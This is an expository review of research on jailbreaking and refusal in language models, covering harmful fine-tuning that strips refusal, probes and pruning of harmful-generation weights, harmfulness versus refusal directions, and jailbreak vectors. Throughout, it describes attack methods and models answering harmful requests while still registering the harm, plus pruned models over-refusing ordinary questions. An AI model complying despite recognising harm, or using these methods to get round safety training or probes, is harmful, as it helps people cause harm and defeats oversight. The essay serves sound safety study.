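Toxic language is a modest kind of harm, and GPT-2 never learned to refuse anything. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) studied two extensively safety-trained chat models, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat. They fine-tuned each model on a few harmful requests paired with harmful answers, then tested it on 330 other requests from 11 categories, including malware and fraud. GPT-4 scored the answers, and the harmfulness rate is the share that received the worst possible score.

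Ten examples raised the rate for GPT-3.5 Turbo from 1.8% to 88.8%, at a cost of less than $0.20. For Llama-2, ten examples and five training updates raised it from 0.3% to 50.0%, and fifty or a hundred examples raised it to about 80%.

Fine-tuning on ten examples can't have taught the models much about 11 kinds of harm. The simplest explanation is that the models already had the capability and the fine-tuning stopped them from refusing to use it. But the judge scored whether an answer violated the developers' usage policies, so the results don't show how well the harmful instructions would have worked.

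Even harmless training data weakened refusal. After one pass through Alpaca, a common dataset of ordinary instructions and answers, the harmfulness rate rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama-2. More recently, *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) reports that harmful fine-tuning still breaks refusal in three code models, and *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) documents the same kind of decline after harmless fine-tuning.

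### Reading answers that a model refuses to give

Fine-tuning changes the model, so it leaves some doubt about what the model contained beforehand. A probe avoids this problem because it only reads activations. Shrivastava and Holtzman (2025), in *Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models*, used probes to look for answers that three open chat models (2 to 9 billion parameters) normally refuse to give.

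Their questions had numerical answers, such as the average IQ of people in a given occupation or their rate of substance abuse. Many of these quantities have no reliable true value. Shrivastava and Holtzman wanted to predict the model's answers, right or wrong, so they first jailbroke the model and recorded its number for each occupation. Separately, they gave the unmodified model a bland sentence stating that a document describes that occupation, with no mention of IQ or drugs, and saved the activations at the last token.

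The probe was a linear regression from these activations to the jailbroken answers. It finds the weights $w$ that minimise

$$\|Aw-y\|^2+\lambda\|w\|^2$$

where each row of $A$ holds the activations for one occupation, $y$ lists the model's jailbroken answers, and $\lambda$ sets a penalty on large weights that discourages overfitting. Shrivastava and Holtzman then tested the probe on occupations it had not seen. They did the same for countries, political figures and invented names.

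For the largest model, Google's Gemma 2 9B, the correlation between the probe's predictions and the jailbroken answers was around 0.7 for most questions and above 0.9 for some. At a correlation of 0.7, the predictions account for about half the variation in the answers. The two smaller models gave clearly weaker results, though many of their correlations were near 0.6. Correlations were much higher for countries and occupations than for political figures and invented names. These figures somewhat overstate the probe's accuracy, because each comes from whichever layer gave the best result on the test data.

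Base models answer such questions without a jailbreak, so Shrivastava and Holtzman could test whether the information dates from pretraining. They trained probes on the base models' activations and answers, then applied them to the chat models. On many questions, these probes predicted the chat model's jailbroken answers about as well as probes trained on the chat model itself, but on others they did much worse. Where the transfer worked, fine-tuning had evidently left the relevant part of the representation in place.

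It is harder to say whether the refused information influences anything else the model does. Shrivastava and Holtzman asked the models to compare pairs of occupations, for example on IQ, and used the Bradley-Terry model to convert as many as 15,000 comparisons into a score for each occupation. In Gemma 2 9B, the rank correlation between these scores and the probe's predictions exceeded 0.7 for two attributes, IQ and the percentage of women. They take this as a sign that the model uses the refused information in its judgements.

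But the models refused to make the comparisons too, so Shrivastava and Holtzman had to jailbreak them again. The result shows that two kinds of jailbroken answer are consistent with each other and with the probe, but not that refused information affects answers the models give willingly, such as careers advice, which is the risk Shrivastava and Holtzman raise. They also didn't intervene on the activations. A probe that had picked up an occupation's pay or prestige could predict fairly well the IQ a model would assign to it, even if the model stored no such number. And because the method needs numerical answers, it can't be used to test whether a model retains instructions for a harmful task.

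### Finding the weights behind harmful answers

Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested the capability more directly in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*. They removed individual weights from a model to find those that are necessary for producing harmful answers but not for ordinary tasks.

They began by collecting 412 harmful answers from a jailbroken copy of each model. The loss for an answer is $L=-\log p(\text{answer}\mid\text{request})$, so it is low when the model finds the answer probable. Each weight $W$ then gets the score

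$$I(W)=W\cdot\frac{\partial L}{\partial W}$$

averaged over the answers. The score estimates what would happen if the weight were zero. To a first approximation, moving a weight from $W$ to 0 changes the loss by $-W\cdot\partial L/\partial W$, or $-I(W)$.

A weight of 0.5 with a gradient of −0.2 has a score of −0.1. Setting the weight to zero would raise the loss by about 0.1 and make the harmful answer about 10% less probable, so this weight supports the answer. If the gradient were +0.2, the score would be +0.1, and removing the weight would make the harmful answer more probable. Earlier studies often ignored the score's sign and would have treated the two weights as equally important. Orgad and colleagues kept the sign and considered only weights with negative scores.

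Many weights that support harmful answers also support every other kind of answer, since a model needs grammar for both. To protect these, the researchers computed scores on 412 ordinary instructions and answers. This time they did ignore the sign, because they wanted to keep any weight with a large influence in either direction. They then pruned, or set to zero, the weights in

$$S_{\text{harmful}}(q)-S_{\text{ordinary}}(p)$$

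where $S_{\text{harmful}}(q)$ is the fraction $q$ of weights that most support harmful answers, $S_{\text{ordinary}}(p)$ is the fraction $p$ that matters most for ordinary ones, and the minus sign removes any weight that is in both. They chose $p$ and $q$ on separate data to make harmful answers rare while keeping accuracy on trivia questions high.

The pruned weights made up about 0.0005% to 0.001% of each model, which is at most about 80,000 weights in a model with 8 billion parameters. The main tests used Llama 3.1 8B and the 14- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen 2.5. An automated judge scored answers from 0 to 1 for both willingness and useful detail. When the researchers forced the models to begin with the opening of a harmful answer, pruning lowered the score from 0.55 to 0.04 for Llama and from 0.17 to nearly zero for the 14-billion Qwen model. The pruned models often went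 back to refusing partway through. When the researchers also removed the weights responsible for refusal, the pruned models often produced repetitive or incoherent text.

General abilities declined much less. Accuracy on trivia questions fell from 68% to 64% for Llama and from 69% to 65% for Qwen 14B. On standard benchmarks, instruction-following dropped the most.

Several checks suggest that the method found weights specific to harmful generation. Pruning the same number of random weights of similar size had essentially no effect. Pruning the next weights in the ranking reduced harmful answers, but less than pruning the top ones. Orgad and colleagues also tried the method on factual knowledge, looking for weights that support correct trivia answers but not other abilities. It failed there because accuracy and harmful output declined together, so harmful generation is easier to separate from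 the rest of the model than factual recall is.

Pruning was not a complete defence, however. In another test, which combined a fixed opening with the removal of refusal, the pruned Llama model still scored 0.35, about half the unpruned model's 0.67, and the pruned 32-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 0.46. Against an attack that used very long prompts, pruning cut Llama's score by only 44%, compared with more than 90% for both Qwen models.

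### Different harms share weights

A model might have a separate set of weights for each kind of harm. To test this, Orgad and colleagues chose the weights using one category of harm and measured the effect on another. They excluded examples that fit both categories, such as requests for malware that steals personal data when testing transfer from malware to privacy violations.

Pruning the weights for one category of harm substantially reduced harmful answers in almost all the others. Pruning the weights identified from malware requests, for instance, also reduced hate speech and instructions for physical harm. The weights for different harms overlapped considerably but had almost no overlap with the weights for trivia questions.

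These requests have little subject matter in common, so the shared weights probably have more to do with producing the kind of answer that models learn to refuse than with knowledge of any one subject. The overlap was partial, so the paper's later title, which claims only that harms share a mechanism, fits the evidence better than the stronger title of an earlier version, *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content Using a Distinct, Unified Mechanism*.

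### Alignment reorganises the capability without disabling it

The weights behind harmful answers are easier to separate in some models than in others. Orgad and colleagues could cut harmful output by 92.2% in the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B, but by only 47.5% in the base version, when they limited the loss in trivia accuracy to 5 percentage points. Mistral 7B Instruct, which was trained to follow instructions but had no explicit safety training, also showed little separation once they removed its refusals.

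OLMo 3 7B's developers released checkpoints from every stage of training, so researchers can follow this process as the model is trained. The table shows the largest reduction in harmful output from pruning that lowered trivia accuracy by at most 10 points. The last two columns cover only the checkpoints after instruction training, from which the researchers also removed refusal.

| OLMo 3 7B checkpoint | Reduction with a fixed opening | Reduction with refusal also removed | Score before pruning, with refusal removed |
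|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 47.1% | – | – |
| Mid-training | 54.7% | – | – |
| Long-context training | 77.6% | – | – |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 82.4% | 38.5% | 0.60 |
| DPO | 98.0% | 94.1% | 0.64 |
| Reinforcement learning | 99.1% | 95.6% | 0.62 |

After supervised fine-tuning, pruning worked well only while the model could still refuse, because it mostly strengthened the refusal. After DPO, pruning disrupted harmful generation even in a model that could no longer refuse. Orgad and colleagues conclude that alignment training first installs a refusal gate and later concentrates what harmful generation depends on into a small set of weights. They call this concentration mechanistic compression.

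A 10-point allowance is generous for a model that answers only about 45% of the trivia questions correctly. With a 5-point limit, the reductions with refusal removed were 38.5% after supervised fine-tuning, 83.1% after DPO and 72.8% after reinforcement learning. The jump at DPO remains under the stricter limit, but it comes from one series of checkpoints, and the stages differ in their data as well as their method. Orgad and colleagues say that a controlled experiment would be needed to tell whether DPO itself caused the jump.

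The last column shows that before pruning, and with refusal removed, the model was about as harmful after DPO and reinforcement learning as it was after supervised fine-tuning. Training had made the harmful capability easier to prune but had not removed it. Preference training can reorganise the weights, but as with shallow refusals, it has little left to correct once the model reliably refuses.

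The claim that safety training is superficial is therefore only partly right. Safety training does affect the mechanisms that produce harmful answers, but the trained model still depends on refusing at the right moment, as would a model that refused everything it represented as harmful.

### Producing harm and understanding it

A model needs to understand harm to refuse well, so removing the harmful capability would be less attractive if it also removed that understanding. Orgad and colleagues therefore tested four abilities: producing a harmful answer, refusing a harmful request, explaining why a request is harmful, and detecting whether it is. They pruned for each ability separately and measured the effect on the others.

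| After pruning for harmful generation | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 14B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmfulness of answers (0 to 1) | 0.55 → 0.04 | 0.17 → 0.00 |
| Quality of explanations (1 to 5) | 4.6 → 4.2 | 5.0 → 3.9 |
| Harmful requests labelled harmful | 99% → 100% | 99% → 90% |
| Harmless requests labelled harmful | 2% → 32% | 0% → 8% |

The models lost most of their ability to produce harmful answers and kept most of their ability to detect and explain harm, though the pruned Llama model labelled nearly a third of harmless requests harmful. These figures depend on the researchers starting the models' answers for them. Without this help, both pruned models refused nearly every request to explain why something was harmful, apparently because the subject itself now triggered a refusal.

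Conversely, pruning the weights for refusal left the models able to produce harmful answers, though it damaged their explanations of why requests were harmful. After one version of this pruning, Qwen explained that a request about pirating software was harmful because "pirate software" might mean games about pirates. The sets of weights for the four abilities hardly overlapped.

The ability to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones was harder to isolate. The researchers could remove it from Qwen while leaving most other abilities in place, but every attempt in Llama also reduced trivia accuracy and made the model's text less coherent. In Llama, at least, this ability seems to depend on the same weights as general language understanding.

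Refusal also depends on a narrower band of layers than harmful generation, whose weights are few but scattered through the network. Removing refusal weights from only five to seven consecutive layers worked as well as removing them from the whole model. For harmful generation, the smallest range that matched whole-model removal covered half the layers in Llama, and in the Qwen models even half was not enough.

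### How much the pruning removes

Orgad and colleagues fine-tuned the pruned models on 30 harmful examples to test whether they still had the underlying knowledge. The models largely went back to generating harmful content. As with the ten examples in 2023, 30 examples are too few to teach a model about many kinds of harm, so most of the knowledge must have survived the pruning.

Some of the pruned models' recovered answers had the headings and numbered steps of a harmful answer without the substance. A second judge rated how useful each answer would be to a malicious user, from 1 to 10. Unpruned models that had the same fine-tuning received a median of 9, while the pruned models received low ratings more often because of these answers. One pruned model, asked for a poem praising a genocide, wrote a poem condemning it. Pruning therefore did more than block access to an intact ability, but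 it did not erase what the model knew. Data filtering and unlearning aim to remove that knowledge.

Orgad and colleagues claim that the pruned weights are necessary for harmful generation, not that they are sufficient. If they keep only these weights and set all others to zero, the model collapses. Writing a harmful answer also takes grammar, reasoning and factual knowledge, which the method is designed to leave intact. The pruned weights are better understood as a part that harmful generation can't easily do without than as the place where a model stores harmful content.

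The pruning also affected harmless requests close to subjects that models learn to refuse. Llama's refusal rate on ordinary questions about financial advice rose from 2.3% to 70.1%. The Qwen models still answered most of these questions, but the 14-billion-parameter version began with an apology in 73% of cases. Orgad and colleagues present the method as a way to study models, not as a defence ready for use.

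The largest model tested had 32 billion parameters. Among the Qwen models, separation improved with size, from none at 1.5 billion parameters to the clearest at 14 and 32 billion. Nobody outside the companies can run the same test on the leading commercial models, so the available evidence on those models comes from how well they perform once jailbroken.

*The Jailbreak Tax* (2025) measured how well models perform after a jailbreak by training them to refuse harmless questions on subjects such as mathematics and biology, where answers are easy to check, and then jailbreaking them. The attacks got past the refusals but often made the answers worse. This raised the hope that a jailbroken model would be too impaired to be dangerous.

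The impairment shrinks as models improve. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on the company's models. They used five sets of multiple-choice questions, mostly on biology. Claude Haiku 4.5, the weakest model, lost 33.1% of its performance on average, while Opus 4.6, the strongest, lost 7.7% when it could reason at length. Weaker models often failed to understand the disguised questions.

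Multiple-choice questions are an imperfect measure of how well a model can help somebody carry out an attack, and the jailbreaks reduced performance more on tasks that required more reasoning. In a preliminary test on a longer agentic task, some of the same jailbreaks reduced the performance of a version of Opus 4.6 by an average of 40%.

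## Does a jailbroken model still recognise that the request is harmful?

The models that Orgad and colleagues pruned could still detect harmful requests after losing most of their ability to answer them. An unpruned model can do both. During a successful jailbreak, it might no longer represent the request as harmful, or it might still represent it as harmful and answer anyway. Recognition-refusal coherence can only help in the second case. Researchers have found evidence for both cases, partly because they looked at different places in the prompt.

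### Harmfulness and refusal at different tokens

Chat software adds a few tokens after the user's instruction to mark the end of the user's turn and the start of the model's. Zhao and colleagues noticed that chat models refuse far fewer harmful instructions when these tokens are missing. This suggested that the refusal forms over the added tokens, after the model has processed the instruction. They therefore compared the residual stream at the last token of the instruction with the residual stream at the last token of the whole prompt.

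A model usually refuses harmful instructions and accepts harmless ones, so an activation that tracks harm looks much like one that tracks refusal. The two come apart only when the model makes a mistake. Zhao and colleagues sorted plain instructions, with no jailbreak applied, by whether they were harmful and whether the model refused them. Harmful instructions that the model refused formed one reference cluster, and harmless instructions that it accepted formed the other. They then checked which cluster the mistakes resembled. One way to score this is

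$$s(h)=\cos(h,\mu_{\text{refused harmful}})-\cos(h,\mu_{\text{accepted harmless}})$$

where $h$ is the activation for an instruction and each $\mu$ is the centre of a cluster.

Suppose the model answers a harmful instruction. If its activation at a given position has a cosine similarity of 0.7 with the refused harmful cluster and 0.5 with the accepted harmless one, the score is 0.2, and that position seems to track harm. If the similarities are 0.4 and 0.6, the score is −0.2, and the position seems to track what the model is about to do. In the experiments, one position seemed to track harm and the other seemed to track what the model was about to do.

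| Instruction | Closer cluster at the last instruction token | Closer cluster at the last prompt token |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, but accepted | Refused harmful | Accepted harmless |
| Harmless, but refused | Accepted harmless | Refused harmful |

The activations grouped by harmfulness at the end of the instruction and by refusal at the end of the prompt. Zhao and colleagues also checked neighbouring tokens, but only the last instruction token fitted the harmfulness pattern in all their models, which came from the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 families.

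The researchers note that the clusters could also arise if the last prompt token encodes harmfulness too, but with errors. If the model came to misjudge a harmful request as harmless by the end of the prompt, the request would fall in the harmless cluster at that token and the model would answer it. To rule this out, the researchers had to change the activations and observe the effect.

### A test that separates the two directions

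Subtracting the centre of the harmless cluster from the centre of the harmful cluster at the last instruction token gives a harmfulness direction. The last prompt token gives a refusal direction. In Llama 2, the two directions have a cosine similarity of only about 0.1. Chua and colleagues found that the similarity in Llama 3.1 8B is lowest in the late layers. They also found the same structure in five model families.

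Adding either direction makes a model refuse harmless requests, so refusals alone can't show that the directions represent different things. Zhao and colleagues therefore designed the reply inversion task, in which recognising harm and refusing call for opposite words. The prompt gives the user's request and asks whether it could cause harm, and the model should reply "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise.

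| What the user wants | Normal reply | Harmfulness direction | Refusal direction added |
|---|---|---|---|
| To make a cake | No | Certainly (direction added) | No |
| To make a bomb | Certainly | No (direction subtracted) | No |

Adding the harmfulness direction makes the model treat a cake as dangerous, and removing it makes the model treat a bomb as safe. The refusal direction produces the reply "No" in both cases. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the harmfulness direction changes how the model interprets the request, while the refusal direction mostly promotes words that express refusal.

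They also conclude that steering along the refusal direction leaves the model's judgement of harm unchanged, but the test supports this less well. If the refusal direction pushes the model towards "No" whatever the request, the reply doesn't reveal how the model judged it. In the bomb example, nobody would infer from the "No" that the model had come to consider bombs harmless. Still, the test shows that the two directions have different effects.

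The harmfulness direction also varied more across risk categories than the refusal direction did, so a single vector may capture refusal better than it captures harm.

### Jailbreaks that leave recognition in place

Zhao and colleagues next applied their cluster scores to jailbreaks that used optimised suffixes, persuasion or prompt templates. They call the score at the instruction token the model's belief about harmfulness and the score at the last prompt token its belief about refusal. For jailbreak prompts, the refusal score was negative overall, but the harmfulness score remained high for some of them. In those cases, the model still represented the request as harmful even though the jailbreak suppressed the refusal.

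Harmful fine-tuning had a similar effect. When Zhao and colleagues trained models to accept harmful instructions, the internal signal of harmfulness hardly changed. This is consistent with how quickly fine-tuning removes refusals, since a few examples may only have to change the model's response and not how it represents the request.

Zhao and colleagues turned this signal into a detector, Latent Guard, which classifies a request by the cluster its activation falls in at the last instruction token. On persuasion prompts that had jailbroken Qwen2, they report an accuracy of 75% for Latent Guard and 17.8% for Llama Guard 3 8B, a separate model that Meta trained to detect unsafe content. Latent Guard also did well at identifying harmless requests that the models had wrongly refused.

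Because those persuasion prompts had already succeeded, the 75% is also a rough estimate of the recognition-refusal gap. In about three quarters of these jailbreaks, Qwen2 answered while its internal state was still on the harmful side. A model that refused everything it recognised as harmful would still have answered the remaining quarter, where the internal state was not on the harmful side.

### Jailbreaks that weaken the harmfulness signal

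Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2024) found in *Understanding Jailbreak Success* that successful jailbreaks often lower the harmfulness signal in a model's activations. They studied four chat models (Vicuna 7B and 13B, Qwen1.5 14B and MPT 7B) using 25 types of jailbreak and 352 harmful requests. To find a harmfulness direction, they had ChatGPT rewrite each harmful request as a harmless one with mostly the same words and sentence structure, and averaged the differences in activations between the two versions. This matching makes the direction less likely to reflect differences in phrasing.

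When a harmful request came without a jailbreak, the activations became much more aligned with this direction towards the end of the instruction and stayed aligned as the refusal began. Adding a successful jailbreak lowered the alignment at the end of the instruction in most models. The reduction was largest in Vicuna 13B and much smaller in MPT 7B.

The two jailbreak types that lowered the harm signal most did not have the highest success rates, and one that lowered it relatively little in Qwen succeeded on 96.88% of requests. This suggests that jailbreaks do not work only by hiding harm. Ball and colleagues suggest that a model may sometimes register the harm without triggering a refusal, or that its tendency to follow instructions may outweigh its tendency to refuse. They describe their evidence as correlational. Earlier work by Andy Zou and colleagues found that Vicuna could still tell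 harmful from harmless instructions under two types of jailbreak.

Where the activations are measured also matters. Ball and colleagues measured them at the tag that ends the user's instruction. Arditi and colleagues had found the refusal direction in the tokens after the instruction, and Zhao and colleagues later found that activations at the end of the prompt reflect refusal more than harmfulness. Some of the apparent loss of recognition may therefore be a loss of refusal, which any successful jailbreak has to cause.

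Ball and colleagues knew of the result on refusal and repeated the analysis with a harmfulness direction averaged over all the tokens of the instruction. The pattern was similar, but the reductions were smaller in every model except MPT 7B. So token position probably explains only part of the disagreement with Zhao and colleagues. The remaining disagreement is compatible with Zhao and colleagues' own results, in which the harmfulness score stayed high for only some jailbreaks. In the version published in 2026, Ball and colleagues still conclude that effective jailbreaks noticeably reduce a model's perception of harm.

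They also found that very different jailbreaks change a model's activations in similar ways. For each type of jailbreak, they averaged the difference between the activations on requests with and without it. Subtracting this jailbreak vector while the model ran stopped most jailbreaks that had previously worked, including those of other types. Depending on the vector and the model, between 0% and 14% still succeeded, compared with 57% to 71% after subtracting a random vector of the same length. Adding a jailbreak vector to the activations on harmful requests without a jailbreak made the models answer 27% to 93% of them, compared with at most 19% for a random vector.

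This is good evidence that jailbreaks share a mechanism, but it doesn't identify which one. Jailbreak vectors could resemble each other because they all make the request seem less harmful to the model, because they all suppress refusal, or because they all do some of both.

### Judging a request and answering it

Asking a model is a more direct way to find out whether it can recognise a disguised request. In one test from *Why Not Act on What You Know?*, Ding, Kuang and colleagues (2025) asked five open models whether each of 500 prompts from a single type of jailbreak was harmful. Separately, they gave the models the same prompts to answer.

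| Model | Judged harmful | Answered safely | Judged harmful but answered unsafely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67% | 53% | 26.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 92% | 35% | 57.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 84% | 8% | 78.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 100% | 21% | 79.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 99% | 37% | 62.6% |

The larger Llama model was better than the smaller one at identifying the harmful prompts but worse at resisting them, so better judgement does not by itself make a model safer. The size of the gap between judgement and resistance is specific to this attack, though, which the researchers chose partly for its high success rate. Since all 500 prompts were harmful, a model could have scored 100% on judgement by calling every prompt harmful.

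The last column combines two separate runs, so it doesn't show that the model recognised the harm while it was answering. Ding and colleagues compared the internal representations from the two runs in three of the models. At the last token in the final layer, plain harmful prompts and harmless ones formed separate groups. Jailbreaks moved the harmful prompts towards the harmless group, and adding an instruction to judge the request moved them back.

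The models also relied on different words when answering than when judging. The researchers deleted each token in turn to measure its influence on the output, then calculated what share of the original harmful request's tokens ranked among the 15 most influential. For Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2, this share was 0.16 when the model answered and 0.33 when it judged. For Llama 3.1, the shares were 0.21 and 0.30.

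Asking a model whether a request is harmful therefore changes the processing that the question is supposed to reveal. A model may be able to recognise a disguised request as harmful when asked but not do so in ordinary use, as Bin Safi found for rewritten requests. But Ding and colleagues read the activations at the last token, so the shift towards harmless requests could also reflect a suppressed refusal.

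The SAGE defence is meant to make the model act on its judgement that a request is harmful. It adds instructions to check each request for harm and to refuse if the model finds any. On two of the harder attacks, Gemma 2's answers had an average harm score of 4.45 on a scale from 1 to 5, which SAGE reduced to 1. With only the instructions on how to respond, the score was 3.58, and with only the instructions to check for harm, it was 2.05. Checking alone helped a great deal, but the model reliably acted on its verdict only when the prompt also told it how to respond.

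Models that reason before answering do not necessarily make this check unprompted. DeepSeek R1, one such model, averaged 4.42 across four attacks without SAGE and 1.00 with it. Ding and colleagues read its reasoning under SAGE and found that the model consistently identified the harmful content.

### Recognition before the answer begins

Probes can test recognition and refusal on the same prompt without asking the model an extra question. In *Quantifying Large Language Model Attacks Through the Lens of Model Cognition*, Liu, He and colleagues trained a small probe on the last-token activations at each layer of several open models. They then surrounded harmful prompts with text that changed the prompts' apparent meaning or purpose. Refusals fell by 41%, but the performance of the middle-layer probes fell by only 6%. Liu, He and colleagues call this a recognition-enforcement gap, because the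 signal that the prompt is harmful is present before the answer begins and the model fails to act on it.

They also compared the activations without relying on a trained probe. If $C^{(l)}$ is the cosine similarity between the activations on two prompts at layer $l$, the average distance between the prompts across $L$ layers is

$$\frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\left(1-C^{(l)}\right)$$

In Qwen 2.5 7B, the representations of harmful prompts with a misleading introduction had an average distance of 0.09 from those of the original harmful prompts and 0.22 from those of harmless prompts with a similar meaning. The modified prompts were also closer to the harmful originals for every other kind of change the researchers measured, in both this model and Llama 3.1 8B. This suggests that a modified prompt keeps much of its original representation. But it also keeps most of its original words, which would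 bring the two representations closer whether or not the model recognises the harm.

Liu and colleagues write that the separable activations their probes found do not mean that the model "understands" malicious intent, and they don't claim that the model uses these signals when it generates an answer.

The probes' training data is another reason for caution. The 1,000 harmful examples came from a collection of text prompts based on explicit images, and the 1,000 harmless ones were similarly structured descriptions of scenes at home. A probe trained on this contrast might learn a general signal of harm, or it might learn to distinguish sexual descriptions from domestic ones. In Llama 3.1 8B, the probes flagged 91.1% of the prompts in a collection of jailbreaks involving illegal activity and other violations. They may have detected harm in those prompts, or they may have flagged them only for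 being unlike the domestic descriptions.

Results on more varied text were weaker. Liu and colleagues combined probes from several layers into a detector and tested it on 5,350 labelled texts, including tweets. Its AUROC ranged from 0.60 to 0.78, where 0.5 is chance. The probes in Qwen3-4B also became highly accurate after one layer, before the model has done much to process the prompt's meaning, so at that depth they probably rely largely on vocabulary.

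### What a harmfulness probe detects

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested whether such probes detect harm or only features that accompany it in the training data. They trained probes on the last layer's representation of the last token in seven models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. The harmless examples came from one dataset of everyday instructions, and the harmful ones from one of two other datasets. The probes were nearly perfect on new prompts from the same sources, but not on prompts from other sources.

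| Test prompts | Range of accuracy |
|---|---|
| Same sources as the training prompts | 98.8–100% |
| Harmless prompts from a new source | 79.2–95.2% |
| Harmful prompts from one new source (HarmBench) | 0.0–30.5% |
| Harmful prompts from another new source (AdvBench) | 0.4–43.4% |

Wang and colleagues summarise the drop as 15 to 99 percentage points, although it was sometimes as small as 4 on the new harmless prompts. The probes mostly failed by labelling new harmful prompts harmless. Accuracy near zero is much worse than guessing, so the probes must have learned a cue that predicted the wrong label on the new prompts. For example, if the harmful training prompts were mostly questions and the harmless ones mostly commands, a probe could score perfectly in training and then label every harmful command harmless.

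Several further tests support this explanation. In one, a classifier that only counted words and short phrases, with no access to a language model's activations, was 84% to 100% accurate, and usually above 95%, on prompts from the same sources as its training data. High accuracy on these datasets is therefore weak evidence that a probe detects anything beyond vocabulary.

Wang and colleagues then replaced the harmful content of prompts with harmless content but kept the grammar, so a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes correctly classified only 8% to 37% of these prompts as harmless. When the researchers rephrased the same content, accuracy rose to between 82.7% and 100%. The probes also gave false positives on 40% to 80% of harmless prompts that contained alarming words, such as a question about killing a Python process.

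Using a different classifier or testing base models instead of instruction-tuned ones made little difference. But when the researchers asked three of the models whether prompts were harmful, they were right 96.5% to 100% of the time. The models could therefore distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones using information that the probes had not found.

### Did the probes look in the wrong place?

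Wang and colleagues' probes could have missed a harmfulness signal. If their prompts included the tokens that the software adds after the instruction, they probed the last of those tokens, where Zhao and colleagues found that models represent refusal instead of harmfulness. The choice of layer doesn't explain the low accuracy, since on new harmful prompts, probes in three models were 23% to 33% accurate in the first layer, 32% to 46% in the middle layer and 34% to 43% in the last. But Wang and colleagues did not vary the token position, so a probe at the last token of the instruction might have done better.

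However, the probes' token position is unlikely to explain the whole failure. Models usually refuse undisguised AdvBench requests. In a sample of 50, Ding and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B refused 92% and Qwen 2.5 7B refused all of them. If the last token encodes refusal, a probe there could have caught these requests by detecting the coming refusal. But Wang and colleagues' probes missed at least 58% of them in Llama and 88% in Qwen. And if the prompts had no added tokens, the probes were already reading the last token of the instruction.

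The training data is a more likely cause. With thousands of dimensions and only a few hundred training prompts, many directions separate the two classes perfectly. Nothing in the training favours the direction that tracks harm over one that tracks phrasing. A better position might make harm easier to find, but the training prompts would still need to rule out the other directions, as Ball and colleagues tried to do by matching harmful and harmless questions.

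The same objection could apply to Zhao and colleagues' clusters. If the harmful instructions shared a style, they might group together whether or not the model answered them. The reply inversion test is the best response, because adding a direction that encoded only phrasing should not make a model reply that baking a cake could cause harm.

Some simple detectors do generalise. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* describes one that measures the harmfulness signal at every layer and classifies how it changes across layers, including its slope and where it first appears. On adversarial jailbreaks, it has an F1 score of 98.4, compared with 96.9 for separate guard models. F1 accounts for both missed harms and false alarms. The detector's average F1 over eight benchmarks was 89.3 for OLMo2-7B. Wang and colleagues' results are therefore a strong case against one common way of training and testing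 probes, but they don't show that models lack a usable harmfulness signal.

### Decoding, causing and knowing

Saying that a model recognises harm can mean that a classifier can decode harmfulness from the model's activations, that those activations affect the model's behaviour, or that the model knows the request is harmful. Each of these claims requires more evidence than the one before.

Whether a classifier can detect harmfulness from a model's representations depends on the classifier and the test prompts as well as on the model. Liu and colleagues searched for text that, when appended to a harmful prompt, would make a probe classify the prompt as harmless. The search always succeeded against a single-layer probe, taking 13.1 steps on average, but succeeded at most 58% of the time against their multi-layer detector. The harmful request stayed in the prompt throughout, so a changed classification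 did not mean that the request had become less harmful.

The evidence that a harmfulness signal causes behaviour comes from steering. When Zhao and colleagues changed the harmfulness direction, both refusals and answers about harm changed. Ball and colleagues also produced refusals by adding their direction, but they took it from a position associated with refusal, so this doesn't show whether the direction represents harmfulness or refusal.

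A model can have a harmfulness direction before that direction has much influence on refusal. *harmfulness directions in olmo* took harmfulness directions from different points in the OLMo models' training and used them to steer the final instruction-tuned model. Directions from late in pretraining had a modest effect of the expected kind, and those from any later stage had a much stronger effect. Later training may have connected an existing representation of harm to the model's responses. It may also have changed the representation, so that the older directions no longer matched it well.

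Knowledge is a higher standard still. We expect a person who knows that a request is harmful to notice the harm in unfamiliar wording, be able to point it out, and consider it when deciding what to do. This suggests that a model's internal state should track harm across changes in wording and influence several kinds of behaviour. Zhao and colleagues' direction partly meets the second condition, since it affects both refusals and judgements. It is less clear that it meets the first, because some jailbreaks weaken the signal and Latent Guard missed a quarter of the persuasion prompts.

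For some jailbreaks, then, there is good evidence that a signal that can cause refusal is still present while the model complies. This is enough for a gap between recognition and refusal, whether or not the model understands harm as a person would. The general claim that jailbroken models know they are doing harm is too strong.

### The same gap outside safety

Models also answer harmless questions that they should decline because no one can know the answer. Llama 3.1 8B was tested on 3,369 questions, of which 1,031 were unanswerable, for example because they asked for a prediction about the future. A linear probe at layer 15 separated the answerable questions from the unanswerable ones with a balanced accuracy (which gives both types equal weight) of 97.4%. But the model declined only 24.4% of the unanswerable questions. The probe also did far better than the model's answers in the medical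 test in *Interpretability without actionability*, by Basu and colleagues.

The model also declined about 27% of the answerable questions, a slightly higher rate than for the unanswerable ones. Some of these refusals may have been sensible, because a question can have an answer that the model doesn't know. Still, whether the model declined had little to do with the distinction the probe detected.

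If anything, the unanswerable questions that the model answered scored as less answerable than those it declined. Along the direction that separates answerable from unanswerable questions, where lower numbers mean less answerable, the ones it answered averaged −1.82 and the ones it declined averaged −1.47. If this direction controlled the decision to decline, the model should have been least likely to answer the questions with the lowest scores.

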